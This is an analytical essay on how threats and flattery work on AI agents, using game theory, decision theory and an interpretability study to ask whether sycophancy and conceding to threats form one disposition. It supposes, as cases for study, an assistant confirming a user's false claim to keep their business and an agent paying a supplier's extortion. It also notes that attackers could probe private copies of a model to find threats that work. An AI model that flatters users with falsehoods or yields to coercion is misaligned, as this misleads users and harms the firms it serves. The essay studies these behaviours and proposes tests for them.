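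Targets may have other reasons to refuse. In a version of Sechser's model with a second confrontation, a weak target sometimes fights so that the coercer will think it is tough and demand less next time. He also mentions experiments in which people turned down offers they considered unfair, even though refusing left them with less money. Refusal can also be a mistake. Finland rejected Stalin's territorial demands in 1939, and after more than three months of war it gave up more land than he had first demanded. The war may have killed 127,000 Soviet soldiers, so Stalin had misjudged Finland as well.

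Sechser warns researchers not to take giving in as a sign of weakness, since a coercer that expected resistance may have asked for little. The warning applies to AI agents too. Under the same threat, one agent might concede to a demand for 80 and another refuse a demand for 400, and both could be following the rule of conceding only when p > c/h, with the same estimate of the damage. To compare their dispositions, a tester would have to give both agents the same demand, threatened harm and reasons to believe the threat.

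### What would make a compliment credible

Now suppose that instead of making a threat, the supplier praises the agent's judgement at length and then asks for the 100. The agent can doubt whether the supplier means the praise, whereas doubt about a threat concerns what the supplier will do next. A compliment is credible if the target has reason to think it sincere. Praise is more credible from someone who also criticises, or who isn't about to ask for anything.

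Flattery comes before the agent decides, so the supplier has nothing left to carry out if the agent refuses. Paying costs 100 and refusing costs nothing, so there is no critical risk to calculate, and an agent that minimises expected cost always refuses. A sincere compliment may still contain useful information. If the supplier says that the agent's last demand forecast was accurate, the agent may have reason to rely on its next forecast, but not to give the supplier 100.

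Schelling's methods of commitment don't help a flatterer either, and some would make things worse. The supplier could make its threats more believable by hiring someone to threaten the firm or by programming the threats to go out automatically. The same methods would make its compliments less believable, because praise that a person is paid to give or that a program sends to everyone isn't evidence of what the supplier thinks. A compliment from a reviewer who rarely praises anything can be more believable because that reputation is evidence of sincerity, but the reputation doesn't force the reviewer to do anything after a refusal.

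Commitment by both sides is harmless when the supplier uses praise. If the supplier is committed to praising the agent and the agent is committed to refusing, the supplier only wastes a few sentences. If the supplier is instead committed to carrying out the threat and the agent is committed to refusing, the two sides lose a combined 425.

### A user who withdraws goodwill

The best case for a closer parallel comes from people whose goodwill is valuable and who reliably withdraw it. Suppose a user's custom is worth 400 a year to the developer of an AI assistant. The user is warm and full of praise, but has dropped nine of the last ten assistants that contradicted them. The user now asks the assistant to confirm a false claim, and confirming it would eventually cost the developer 100 in complaints and corrections. If the assistant disagrees, the developer has a 90% chance of losing 400, an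 expected cost of 360. An assistant that minimised the developer's expected cost would therefore agree with the user, following the same rule by which the purchasing agent pays the supplier.

The user doesn't need a commitment to make this loss credible. A user who dislikes being contradicted would rather leave than stay once the assistant disagrees, so backward induction gives the opposite result from the supplier's case. In this respect the loss of goodwill is more credible than many threats, even if the user has never mentioned leaving and so hasn't threatened anything.

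The parallel does not extend to the target's own commitment. If the developer visibly committed its assistant to never confirming false claims, a user who would threaten to leave only as leverage would have no reason to try it, but a user who sincerely dislikes contradiction would leave anyway. Firmness can deter a threat because the threatener is trying to change the answer. It can't deter disappointment in the same way, although a reputation for candour might lead users who dislike contradiction to choose another assistant from the start.

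The user could also be bluffing. Suppose they like the assistant and would lose 25 in time by switching, but say they will leave unless it agrees. The analysis of the supplier then applies. The user would prefer to stay after a refusal, so the assistant has reason to doubt them. They could commit themselves by paying a competitor in advance, and the developer could discourage them by committing the assistant to candour first. But this user is making a threat, with goodwill at stake, and their earlier compliments don't change the calculation.

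Agreeing with a user to win approval can therefore follow the same logic as conceding to a threat, provided the approval is worth something to the agent and the agent could lose it. Whether a particular agent follows this logic depends on whether its answers change with the size and likelihood of the loss. An assistant that weighed goodwill in this way would agree less readily with a stranger who will never return. If it agrees with the stranger just as readily, the risk of losing the user's business doesn't explain its agreement.

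## How one concession affects later demands

Case B was a single encounter that nobody else heard about. In practice, a supplier that collects 100 this month may ask again next month, and other suppliers may hear that threats work on this firm. The precedent effect is the change in later demands when others learn how the target responded to an earlier one. It can make refusing the better choice even when the agent fully believes the threat and paying would be cheaper today.

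The figures are illustrative and continue from case B, where the supplier demands 100, and carrying out its threat would do 400 in damage and cost the supplier 25. Assume that the supplier has committed itself to carrying out the threat whenever the agent refuses.

### When a threat or a compliment is worth trying

Before threatening the firm, the supplier has to estimate the probability q that the agent will pay. The supplier gains g = 100 if the agent pays and loses k = 25 if the agent refuses, so its average gain is qg − (1 − q)k. This is positive when q > k/(g + k) = 25/125 = 1/5.

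Suppose the supplier tries compliments on an agent that would otherwise refuse to pay. Writing them costs f = 1 whether or not they work, so the supplier earns qg − f on average, which is positive when q > f/g = 1/100.

A high refusal rate can deter threats but hardly deter flattery. If the agent gives in to one attempt in ten, the supplier loses 12.5 on average by threatening it and gains 9 by flattering it. Threats become unprofitable once the agent refuses more than 80% of them, but flattery becomes unprofitable only when it refuses more than 99%.

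This difference comes from the cost of a failed attempt. A supplier that bluffs, and drops the matter when the agent refuses, spends only the cost of a message, so its break-even rate is about as low as the flatterer's. But a flatterer that spent 30 on researching the agent's past successes to make its praise convincing would need to succeed more than 30% of the time to profit.

A supplier that asks for 40 instead of 100 is more likely to get it but gains less from each success, so the threat has to work more than 25/65 of the time, or about 38%, to be worth making.

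The firm can make threats unprofitable without refusing every one. If its agent paid at random in 19% of cases, a supplier who knew this would expect to lose money by making a threat. If a supplier made one anyway, the firm would lose 343 on average instead of 400. This only works if suppliers know the rate, and they can learn little about it from seeing one payment or refusal.

### What the firm saves by refusing

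Suppose refusing costs the firm 400 once and ends the demands. Conceding costs 100 now and brings m further demands for 100 each, which the agent also pays, for a total of 100(1 + m). Refusing is therefore cheaper when m exceeds 3. With five further demands, for example, conceding costs 600.

If refusal deters nobody, the answer reverses and paying costs less, because the later demands arrive whatever the agent does today. Paying every demand, including today's, still costs 100(1 + m), but refusing every demand costs 400(1 + m). Refusing only today's demand and paying the rest costs 300 more than paying from the start, however many demands follow.

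Most real cases probably lie between these two. Let d be the probability that a refusal ends the demands, and suppose the agent pays the m later demands if it doesn't. Refusing costs an extra 300 today and saves 100dm on average, so it is worthwhile when dm exceeds 3. If a refusal has an even chance of ending the demands, it is worthwhile only when the firm expects more than six later demands.

Precedent also raises the critical risk above which the agent should concede, from c/h to c(1 + dm)/h. If refusing would certainly prevent just one later demand, the critical risk doubles from 25% to 50%.

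Everything therefore depends on whether refusals deter later threats. It seems obvious that they would, but economists found it surprisingly hard to explain why.

### The chain-store paradox

In 1978, the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store that operates in several towns and faces one potential rival in each. The rivals decide in turn whether to enter, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. The payoffs rank in the same order as in case B, so the chain store can stand for the firm and the rivals for a series of suppliers.

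| Chain-store game | Case B | Firm | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | The supplier makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The rival enters and the chain shares the market | The agent pays | −100 | +100 |
| The rival enters and the chain starts a price war | The agent refuses and the supplier spreads the claims | −400 | −25 |

Backward induction implies that the chain will never fight a rival, although common sense suggests that it should fight the first few to frighten off the rest. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it shares the market, and the last rival enters because it can foresee this. In the second-last town, a price war can't change what will happen in the last one, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain shares every market.

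Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out a strange consequence of this in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. Even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next one would still expect it to share, because rivals are so certain of the chain's motives that they learn nothing from its past behaviour.

The argument works only if there is a last town to start from. Milgrom and Roberts show that with an endless series of rivals, there can be an equilibrium in which the chain always fights and rivals stay out, provided the chain cares enough about the future. But there can also be an equilibrium in which the chain never fights and every rival enters, regardless of what has happened before. With an endless series of suppliers, the firm's refusals could therefore deter threats, but they would not be certain to.

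### How doubt restores reputation

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) resolved the paradox by making the rivals slightly unsure of the chain's payoffs. In the model, there is a small chance that the chain is "strong" and would rather fight than share even in a single town. Otherwise it is "weak" and has Selten's payoffs. The rivals don't know which it is, but each time the chain fights, they can revise their estimate of the chance that it is strong.

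This gives a weak chain a reason to fight. If it shares even once, it reveals that it is weak, and every later rival enters. If it fights, rivals must consider that it might be strong. Early rivals foresee that even a weak chain would fight to protect its reputation, so they stay out. In Kreps and Wilson's example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong is enough to keep rivals out while more than ten towns remain. Towards the end, a weak chain has less to protect, so it sometimes gives in, and some rivals risk entering.

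Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result in a different way. In their model, rivals suspect that the chain may be following a fixed rule of always fighting, perhaps because it has already committed itself or because its managers don't calculate as game theorists do. Milgrom and Roberts also worked out how many rivals could enter against a chain that always fights before the rest gave up. In one example, a rival enters only if it thinks the chain is at least 75% likely to share. The chain then faces at most 4 entries if rivals initially think there is a one in a thousand chance that it follows the rule, 9 if they think the chance is one in a million, and 14 if they think it is one in a billion.

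The same calculation works for case B. Suppose suppliers think there is a 0.1% chance that the firm is stubborn and always refuses. A supplier makes a threat only if it thinks the agent is at most 80% likely to refuse. By Bayes' rule, each refusal then multiplies the probability that the firm is stubborn by at least 1/0.8, or 1.25. After 30 refusals, that probability is more than 80%, so further threats are not worth making.

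Thirty refusals would cost the firm 12,000, which is more than most reputations are worth to it. In the models, the firm seldom has to pay this much, because suppliers who expect a long run of refusals don't make a first demand. This deterrence works only if the firm has enough at stake in later demands. Kreps and Wilson find that a weak chain store that cares little about the future gives in the first time a competitor enters its market. In case B, if each demand matters r times as much to the firm as the one before, an endless series of later demands matters as much as r/(1 − r) demands today, which exceeds 3 only if r is above 0.75.

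The models also depend on how others interpret a refusal. Kreps and Wilson set aside equilibria in which a rival takes a price war as a sign of weakness, because they think such beliefs aren't sensible. With an AI agent, it is easier to imagine others not taking a refusal as a sign of strength. A supplier might think the agent misread the message and try again with different wording.

Suppliers can have reputations to protect too. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, a single rival can enter repeatedly, and the chain doesn't know whether that rival would profit even from a price war. Both sides may then keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give in first. A supplier that threatens many firms is in a similar position, since backing down once might encourage its other targets to resist. The firm might then lose 400 several times by refusing, and the rule that refusal pays when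 m exceeds 3 would set the threshold too low.

### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

An agent that expects more demands has a reason to refuse the current one, because a reputation for refusing can prevent later demands. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether refusing can also be rational when no more demands will follow.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that causes the best results, so it should pay in a single encounter with a committed supplier. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend the theory of that name as an alternative. Under this theory, the agent should treat its choice as the output of its decision procedure and consider everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it.

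Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to harm herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

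A victim who follows causal decision theory pays, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so she runs the program. A victim who follows functional decision theory reasons that it would face blackmail only if its procedure led to paying, so it refuses, and the blackmailer leaves it alone.

The victim in this theory refuses even if the blackmailer sometimes wrongly expects it to pay. If she makes this mistake 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000 every time. The victim therefore refuses even after receiving the letter, when refusing will cost it $1,000,000. If her error rate were above 0.1%, paying would be the better policy. In case B, the firm loses 100 by paying and 400 by refusing, so a policy of refusing is better as long as suppliers mistakenly threaten refusers less than 25% as often as they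 threaten payers.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also evaluates whole policies. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every possible observation, and the agent chooses one without first taking into account what it has observed. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that someone building an agent that might face blackmail would do better to build one that refuses. They want the agent itself to reason the same way.

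Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers this advice "insane". He imagines someone who could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face a similar situation again. If that person refuses because refusers are rarely blackmailed, they overlook that they are already being blackmailed. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, reports that academic decision theorists mostly don't take the theory seriously, while many people in the online rationalist community do. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* calls the debate an impasse and, as its title suggests, tries to resolve it by treating the theory as one about commitment.

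There is more agreement about what to build. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might want an agent that predictably refuses, if refusing reduces the number of threats it receives over its lifetime. But he points out that the engineer could get the same result by changing what the agent cares about. Someone who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit has a good reason to refuse under causal decision theory. If the purchasing agent counted paying an extortionist as a loss of 350 on top of the 100, it would refuse too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent following causal decision theory would pay for the chance to commit in advance to refusing.

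A firm that decides on its agent's instructions before any threats arrive can therefore mostly ignore the philosophical dispute. It can compare policies by their costs, as both sides would recommend. The dispute matters more for an agent that has no such instructions and first considers its policy after receiving a threat.

### Threateners who ignore the policy

Refusing a threat costs the firm four times as much as paying, so a policy of refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than three-quarters of threats. It won't deter some threateners. A spiteful supplier may want to do the damage, and a criminal may program a computer to send the same threat to every firm on a list and carry it out against any that refuse.

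This is an objection to always refusing, but not to functional decision theory, which recommends paying a threatener whose behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Schwarz objects instead that someone might deliberately punish agents for following functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a problem is unfair, because it punishes agents for how they decide rather than what they do, and one could invent a similar punishment for followers of any theory. Excluding unfair problems may be a reasonable way to compare theories, but a firm has to deal with all the threateners it meets, including unfair ones.

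If an agent concedes only to threateners that ignore its policy, threateners have a reason to ignore it. A supplier could commit to threatening every firm and carrying out every threat, without checking how any firm would respond. The firm might anticipate this and commit its agent to refusing even those threats. Each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has done, because that knowledge might give it a reason to back down. Writers on the subject call this a commitment race. If both sides commit to incompatible policies, the outcome is the worst one for both.

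Commitment races resemble the struggles to commit first that Schelling described, but prediction makes them harder to avoid. When two agents can predict each other well, each may respond to commitments the other has not yet announced, so even thinking about the other side can put an agent at a disadvantage. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally proposed that an agent should avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster. Surrogate goals, which are meant to direct threats at something harmless, are another way to limit the damage without settling who should give in.

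### Many copies of one model

The chain store earns its reputation by its own behaviour. But the same language model can run purchasing agents for many firms, and if its copies behave alike, a threat that works on one will probably work on the rest.

Suppose 200 firms use the same agent. The supplier thinks there is a 10% chance that every copy would pay in response to a certain threat and a 90% chance that every copy would refuse. If only one firm used the agent, the threat wouldn't be worth making, because the break-even rate is 20%. With 200 firms, the supplier can threaten one first and threaten the rest only if that one pays. It has a 10% chance of earning 20,000 and a 90% chance of losing 25, for an expected gain of 1,977.50.

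For N identical copies, the break-even probability falls from k/(g + k) to k/(Ng + k), which is about 1 in 800 here. A flatterer who tests one copy and then moves on to the others breaks even at only about 1 in 20,000. A high refusal rate therefore deters less when there are many copies, because the supplier needs to find only one threat that reliably works.

This calculation assumes that the supplier can predict what the other copies will do from what one copy does. If each copy instead had an independent 10% chance of paying, the supplier would learn nothing about the next copy from the first refusal, and the break-even rate would stay at 20%. Real agents probably fall between these two cases. They may share a model but have different instructions, records and spending limits, so a threat that works on one firm's agent may fail against another that has no authority to pay.

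The supplier may be able to find out without threatening a real firm. If it can use the same model, it can write plausible instructions and try out threats in private. This makes the accurate predictor in Mechanical Blackmail less far-fetched, since running a copy is one way to predict what an agent will do. The possibility of a test also gives an agent that follows causal decision theory a reason to refuse, because refusing in a test causes the supplier to leave the firm alone. Suppose the agent can't tell a test from a real threat, and paying in a test would lead the firm to lose 100 later. With case B's figures, the agent should refuse if it thinks the chance of a test is above 75%.

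Identical copies also make refusals more valuable. Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often, and they expected this to hold well beyond chain stores. If suppliers conclude from one refusal that no copy will pay, that refusal protects all 200 firms.

However, the firm that refuses bears the whole cost. If it expects only one further demand, paying costs it 200 in total and refusing costs it 400, so it is better off paying. But if paying would lead suppliers to demand 100 from each of the other 199 firms, those firms would lose 19,900 in total. All 200 firms would be better off if the agent refused and they shared the loss of 400, at a cost of 2 each. Without an arrangement like this, a developer that wants its model to be known for refusing may have to make the agent act against the interests of the firm it serves.

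A developer can also retrain the agent. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a chain store that gives in once can never recover its reputation, but a new version of an AI agent might refuse threats that the old one gave in to. Suppliers may also try threats on a new version even if the old one always refused, because retraining could have changed how it responds.

### Precedents for flattery

Flattery can set precedents too. If a user discovers that a paragraph of praise makes an assistant endorse any business plan, they can post it online for others to copy. If developers train on user ratings, successful flattery may also affect how later versions respond. Milgrom and Roberts expect reputations to form wherever people are unsure of each other's motives and can observe past dealings, and those conditions apply to flattery as much as to threats. Successful flattery might spread faster than successful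 threats, since anyone can paste a paragraph, while a threatener risks a loss of 25 and perhaps police involvement.

Giving in to flattery can therefore encourage further demands, just as giving in to a threat can. But the prospect of those demands affects the agent's decision differently in the two cases. When a supplier only flatters the agent, refusing costs nothing and paying costs 100(1 + m), so an agent that minimises costs would refuse whatever the value of m. With a committed threat, paying is cheaper when m is below 3, so the prospect of further demands can change the decision.

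Refusing also does less to discourage flatterers. A flatterer with a cost of 1 keeps trying until it thinks the agent is more than 99% likely to refuse, so each refusal may raise its suspicion that the agent is stubborn by only about 1%. If that suspicion starts at one in a thousand, it could take 687 refusals to deter flatterers, compared with 30 for threateners. Milgrom and Roberts note that a chain can't deter rivals who would rather face a price war than stay out. Similarly, refusals can't deter users who enjoy giving compliments, though the agent loses nothing by refusing them.

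The objection has more force when the flatterer's goodwill is valuable. The developer would lose 360 on average by contradicting the user who drops assistants that disagree, and 100 by agreeing. But if three more users hear about the favour and obtain the same one, the developer loses 400 in total by agreeing. Precedent can therefore make refusing the first user the better choice, just as it can with a threat.

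But this is true only if refusing the first user would have stopped the others from asking. A refusal would deter users who copy successful tactics, but not users who sincerely dislike being contradicted. If the copied tactic is to say that they will leave unless the assistant agrees, the users copying it are threatening the assistant.

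## When two kinds of yielding count as one disposition

Refusing a threat can lead to harm that refusing flattery does not, but an agent might still respond to both in the same way. A clerk who does whatever the last caller asked treats callers who compliment him the same way as callers who threaten to sue. Before testing whether an AI agent is like that clerk, a tester has to decide what would make seeking approval and conceding to threats the same disposition.

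### Four standards of sameness

By one standard, two kinds of yielding are one disposition if the same conditions control both. Suppose the purchasing agent agrees with its owner more often when the owner repeats himself, pays the supplier more often when the supplier repeats itself, and ignores everything else about both messages. Both kinds of yielding then depend only on repetition, so they count as one disposition.

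A second standard is that two tendencies are the same disposition if the same part of the model's computation produces both. Researchers look for such internal causes by recording a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and changing some of them to see how this affects the output.

A third standard is origin in training, under which agreeing with the owner and paying the supplier reflect the same disposition if the agent learned both from the same rewards. A fourth is joint variation, which requires that models with a strong tendency toward one also have a strong tendency toward the other, and that changing one tendency changes the other.

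These standards can conflict. Preference training may teach a model both to be polite and to write bulleted lists, but nobody would call those a single tendency. Two agents might also concede under exactly the same conditions even though one learned to do so from stories about ransom and the other from a reward for avoiding bad publicity.

Two traits can vary together across models even if changing one would not change the other. Larger models tend to be better at both chess and French, but extra chess training would not improve a model's French. Sycophancy and concession might likewise go together across models only because careful developers reduce both. That correlation would be enough for a firm choosing among the models on sale, which only needs one score to predict the other. A developer hoping to fix both faults with one round of training needs changes in one to cause changes in the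 other. A firm that expects a new kind of threat needs to know the pattern of response, since a correlation that testers found with small demands may not hold for large ones.

### Dispositions with many triggers

Philosophers have a related debate about whether a disposition can have more than one trigger. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, calls a disposition single-track if one sentence of the form "if x were S, x would be M" describes it adequately. The sentence must be true of everything that has the disposition, leaving interference aside, and must cover every occasion on which the disposition takes effect. If no sentence meets both conditions, the disposition is multi-track.

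A single conditional does not capture fragility. "It would break if hit with a hammer" may be true of all fragile things, but it leaves out a glass breaking when a soprano sings. "It would break if stressed", with "stressed" defined to include every possible trigger, is too broad, because a fragile vase can survive a change of temperature. A general disposition to yield has the same difficulty. "It would yield if threatened" leaves out yielding to flattery, and "it would yield if pressed", where "pressed" covers both, is false of an agent that ignores compliments but pays blackmailers.

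Vetter argues that any disposition whose trigger comes in degrees has infinitely many tracks. In her example, one vase breaks when struck with a force of 5 newtons and another with 1 newton. Both are disposed to break if struck, but their thresholds differ. Threats also come in degrees. One agent may concede to a demand for 100 when the risk of losing 400 reaches 25%, and another only when it reaches 40%, but both are disposed to concede. Approval-seeking and concession therefore each have many tracks, so counting tracks can't settle whether they are one disposition or two.

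An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) suggests a better test, which is whether a single rule covers all the cases. The force on an electron varies with its distance from another charge, so its charge is a multi-track disposition. But one law gives the force at every distance, which is a good reason to treat the charge as one property. Similarly, the critical-risk rule, under which an agent concedes when p > c/h, covers every combination of demand, damage and risk. Yielding to praise, threats and tears counts as one disposition only if some rule connects them.

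Lowe denies that there are any multi-track dispositions, and some philosophers would treat "fragile" as an umbrella term for many simpler dispositions. Vetter herself prefers to define a disposition by its result alone, so that fragile things are, roughly, things that can easily break. Yielding would then be one disposition whatever prompted it, and an agent that yielded in more cases would have more of it. This makes it easy to show that yielding is one disposition, but the result is not very useful, because an agent that yields only to praise and an agent that yields only to threats could have the disposition to the same degree.

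Ordinary words aren't a reliable guide either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against calling "poisonous" multi-track just because a substance might poison humans, dogs or birds, since the word refers to a different disposition depending on which of them the speaker has in mind. "Compliant" may work the same way, meaning compliant towards owners in one conversation and towards suppliers in another.

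Interference can also make behaviour misleading. A fragile glass in thick packaging doesn't break when struck. Philosophers say the packaging masks its fragility, and a firm that gives its agent no authority to pay may be masking a disposition to concede. The opposite case is a mimic. In David Lewis's example, a polystyrene dish is not fragile, but a man who hates polystyrene tears it apart whenever he hears someone strike it. An agent whose accounting software paid every invoice automatically would similarly mimic concession. A "fink" adds or removes a disposition at the moment of testing, like a device that makes a dead wire live whenever something is about to touch it. A developer would create a fink by passing every threatening message to a different model. In all three cases, a tester has to say whether the disposition belongs to the model or to the whole agent.

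### Three kinds of agreement in one model

A study of one language model shows how hard the internal standard is to apply. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-it, an open Google model, 948 situations that put it under social pressure to agree. They ran each situation with a neutral instruction and with three personas, one that agreed out of warmth, one that flattered to win approval, and one that agreed to avoid conflict. Then they subtracted the model's activations under the neutral instruction from its activations under each persona.

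A simple classifier could always identify the model's persona from its activations at the fourteenth layer and later. But another language model, given only the text of the answers, sorted them correctly into five categories just 57.8% of the time. It correctly identified 72% of the approval-seeking answers but only 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding ones, which is no better than guessing.

This suggests that approval-seeking and conflict avoidance are two dispositions with separate causes. But all three kinds of agreement also shared the main direction in which the activations shifted and relied on mostly the same attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Of the 96 heads Jain and colleagues examined, 26 mattered more for agreeing out of warmth, and none mattered specifically for approval-seeking or for conflict avoidance. Whether the two have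 the same internal cause therefore depends on whether one compares the differences in their activations or the components that produce those activations.

The classifier's perfect score may also be less impressive than it sounds, because the personas were different pieces of text and the classifier could have succeeded by detecting the instruction. Jain and colleagues repeated the test without personas, using only situations meant to bring out each kind of agreement, and a classifier trained on these reached 96.7%. The situations also differed in wording, and they acknowledge that the classifier may be responding to regularities in the text.

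The neutral model's activations were closest to those of the conflict-avoiding persona about 85% of the time. Jain and colleagues take this to suggest that preference training makes models avoid conflict more than it makes them seek approval. But to show what the training contributed, they would need to compare the model with a version from before that training. And the conflict-avoiding persona worries about how people will take disagreement, which is much milder than a supplier's threat to do 400 in damage.

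### Three candidate dispositions

At least three dispositions could explain why an agent agrees with its owner, pays the supplier, or does both. An agent that yields for approval gives in when this is likely to please the speaker. An agent that yields to reduce expected losses gives in when refusing would lead to larger losses on average, including those from any later demands. An agent that yields to insistence gives in to any forceful enough demand, so an empty threat would work on it as well as a credible one.

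The table shows how each agent should respond when a tester changes only one feature of a threat. The last row is needed to distinguish an agent that yields to insistence from one that always concedes, because neither would respond to the other changes.

| Change | Yielding for approval | Yielding to lower expected cost | Yielding to insistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is warmer | Yields more | No change | No change |
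| The harm is larger | No change | Yields more | No change |
| The harm is more likely | No change | Yields more | No change |
| Conceding costs more | No change | Yields less | No change |
| Paying would bring further demands | No change, unless the agent also wants those people's approval | Yields less | No change |
| The speaker is a counterpart, not a principal | Yields less, if it seeks only its principal's approval | No change if the costs are the same | No change |
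| The demand is more insistent | Little change once the speaker's wish is clear | No change | Yields more |

These predictions are for pure cases, and a real agent could be a mixture. An approval-seeker that also cares about money would pay less often as the demand rose, so a fall in payments wouldn't by itself show that the agent weighs the demand against the expected harm. Accepting a larger demand when the threatened harm is larger or more likely would be better evidence.

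### A decisive experiment

A tester could give each of the seven features two values and try all 128 combinations as versions of case B. The threatened damage could be 200 or 800, its probability 20% or 80%, and the demand 100 or 300. In half the versions, paying would lead to two more demands of the same size, which the agent would also pay, and refusing would prevent them. The message could be warm or cold, state the demand once or five times, and come from a supplier or one of the firm's owners.

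An agent that minimises expected cost would pay in 40 of the 128 versions. If paying brings no further demands, it pays 100 unless the damage is both small and unlikely, and it pays 300 only when the damage is both large and likely, which makes the expected loss 640. If paying brings two more demands, conceding costs three times as much, so the agent pays only when the demand is 100 and the expected loss is 640.

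An agent that yields to insistence would pay in the 64 versions that repeat the demand. An agent that seeks anyone's approval would pay in the 64 versions that include a warm message. An agent that seeks only the approval of its principal, the owner, would pay in the 32 versions where the owner sends that message. Which versions the agent pays in matters more than how many. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so the tester might run each version 20 times, for 2,560 runs per model.

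Some features are difficult to change separately. A friendly blackmailer may seem less likely to carry out a threat, so the tester should state in the agent's files how often this speaker has followed through, for example on 4 or 16 of the last 20 threats. An agent may also pay an owner simply because owners are entitled to give it instructions. To avoid measuring obedience to authority along with yielding, the tester could make the owner one of two joint owners who must both approve any payment, and have that owner threaten to withdraw business worth the same amount to the firm.

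The same design can test whether an agent confirms a user's false claim. In this case, the harm is losing the user's business, and the cost of conceding is the expense of later corrections. The tester can then compare when the agent agrees with false claims and when it pays in response to threats.

An agent that agrees with users to win approval but gives in to threats to avoid expected losses has two dispositions, judged by what it responds to. An agent that yields to insistence in both settings has one, so a sycophancy test that includes insistent users would give some evidence of how it handles threats. An agent that minimises expected loss in both settings also has one disposition, but it would have no reason to agree in a test where the user has nothing to withdraw. It could therefore earn an excellent sycophancy score and still pay the supplier.

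Testing whether sycophancy and conceding to threats vary together takes many models. If 20 models showed a correlation of 0.3 between the two, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.66, which includes both no relationship and a strong one. Models from the same developer also tend to share data and methods, so 20 models may provide less evidence than 20 independent cases. A correlation alone also can't show that changing one tendency changes the other. To test that, the tester would need to retrain some of the models to be less sycophantic and then repeat the threats.

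### Compliance in people

Psychologists have classified yielding for approval and yielding to threats both as one kind of behavior and as two. In 1958, Herbert Kelman used "compliance" for going along with someone, without being persuaded, to gain a reward or approval or to avoid punishment or disapproval. A year later, John French and Bertram Raven listed reward power and coercive power as separate bases of influence. They noted that it can be hard to say whether withholding a reward is a punishment, and thought the answer depended on how the target saw the situation.

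The Gudjonsson Compliance Scale, which the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson published in 1989, measures both kinds of yielding with one questionnaire. People mark 20 statements about themselves true or false, including "I give in easily to people when I am pressured" and "I try to please others". Gudjonsson designed it to identify people who might confess falsely under pressure or let others coerce them into crime. He defined compliance as going along with requests "for some instrumental gain". According to *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, a study of children aged 10 to 15, this covers both eagerness to please and avoidance of conflict.

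In *Investigating gender differences in the factor structure of the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale*, Drake and Egan (2015) gave the scale to 691 staff and students at a British university to see whether the answers reflected one underlying trait or several. On an index of fit where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is acceptable, a one-trait model scored 0.48, a two-trait model 0.93 and a three-trait model 0.95. Drake and Egan conclude that compliance may be a broad trait with related but distinct dimensions. They don't report how strongly eagerness to please and difficulty with pressure correlate. Gudjonsson's original analysis could not have shown that correlation, because its method kept the dimensions uncorrelated.

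Hang, Gudjonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Gudjonsson compliance scale*, tested a translation on 8,632 students and found three dimensions: difficulty with authority and conflict, eagerness to meet expectations, and social acceptance. The average correlation between two statements was about 0.4 within a dimension and 0.28 across the whole scale. These figures imply that statements from different dimensions correlated at about 0.2, and the dimensions themselves at roughly 0.5. This estimate is rough and averages over all three pairs of dimensions. If it is about right, people's eagerness to meet expectations helps to predict their difficulty with authority and conflict, but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

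The two dimensions also relate differently to other traits. Self-esteem correlated at −0.32 with difficulty with authority and conflict, and at −0.11 with eagerness to meet expectations. But the boundary between the dimensions varies. In the Chinese version, the item "I try to please others" grouped with fear of authority, which Hang and colleagues attribute to an overlap between pleasing and obeying in Chinese culture.

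This is at most a reason to look for a similar relationship in language models. People's fear of conflict and wish to please may go together because of temperament or upbringing, and a model has neither. People also describe themselves only in general terms on the questionnaire, which doesn't specify what harm would follow a refusal or how likely it is. Someone who agrees that they give in easily when pressured could be minimising expected harm, yielding to insistence, or trying to please.

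### Two imaginary agents

Suppose an agent is indifferent to praise but pays every blackmailer. It also tells its owner that a bad contract is bad, however often he insists that it is good. The agent therefore doesn't yield for approval or to insistence in general. It may be minimising expected cost, if every threat so far has been credible and more expensive to refuse than to pay. Or it may yield to insistence only from outsiders. A tester could find out by repeatedly demanding 100 under a threat with a 5% chance of 400 in damage. An agent that minimises expected cost would refuse, because the expected loss is only 20, while one that yields to insistent outsiders would pay.

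Suppose an agent will endorse any business plan after a paragraph of praise but has never paid a blackmailer. It might be unmoved by threats, or it might lack the authority to pay, in which case its record doesn't show what it would do if it could. It might also be refusing to minimise its expected losses, because paying would bring so many further demands that it would lose more overall. In that case, it would pay if the threatened damage were large enough.

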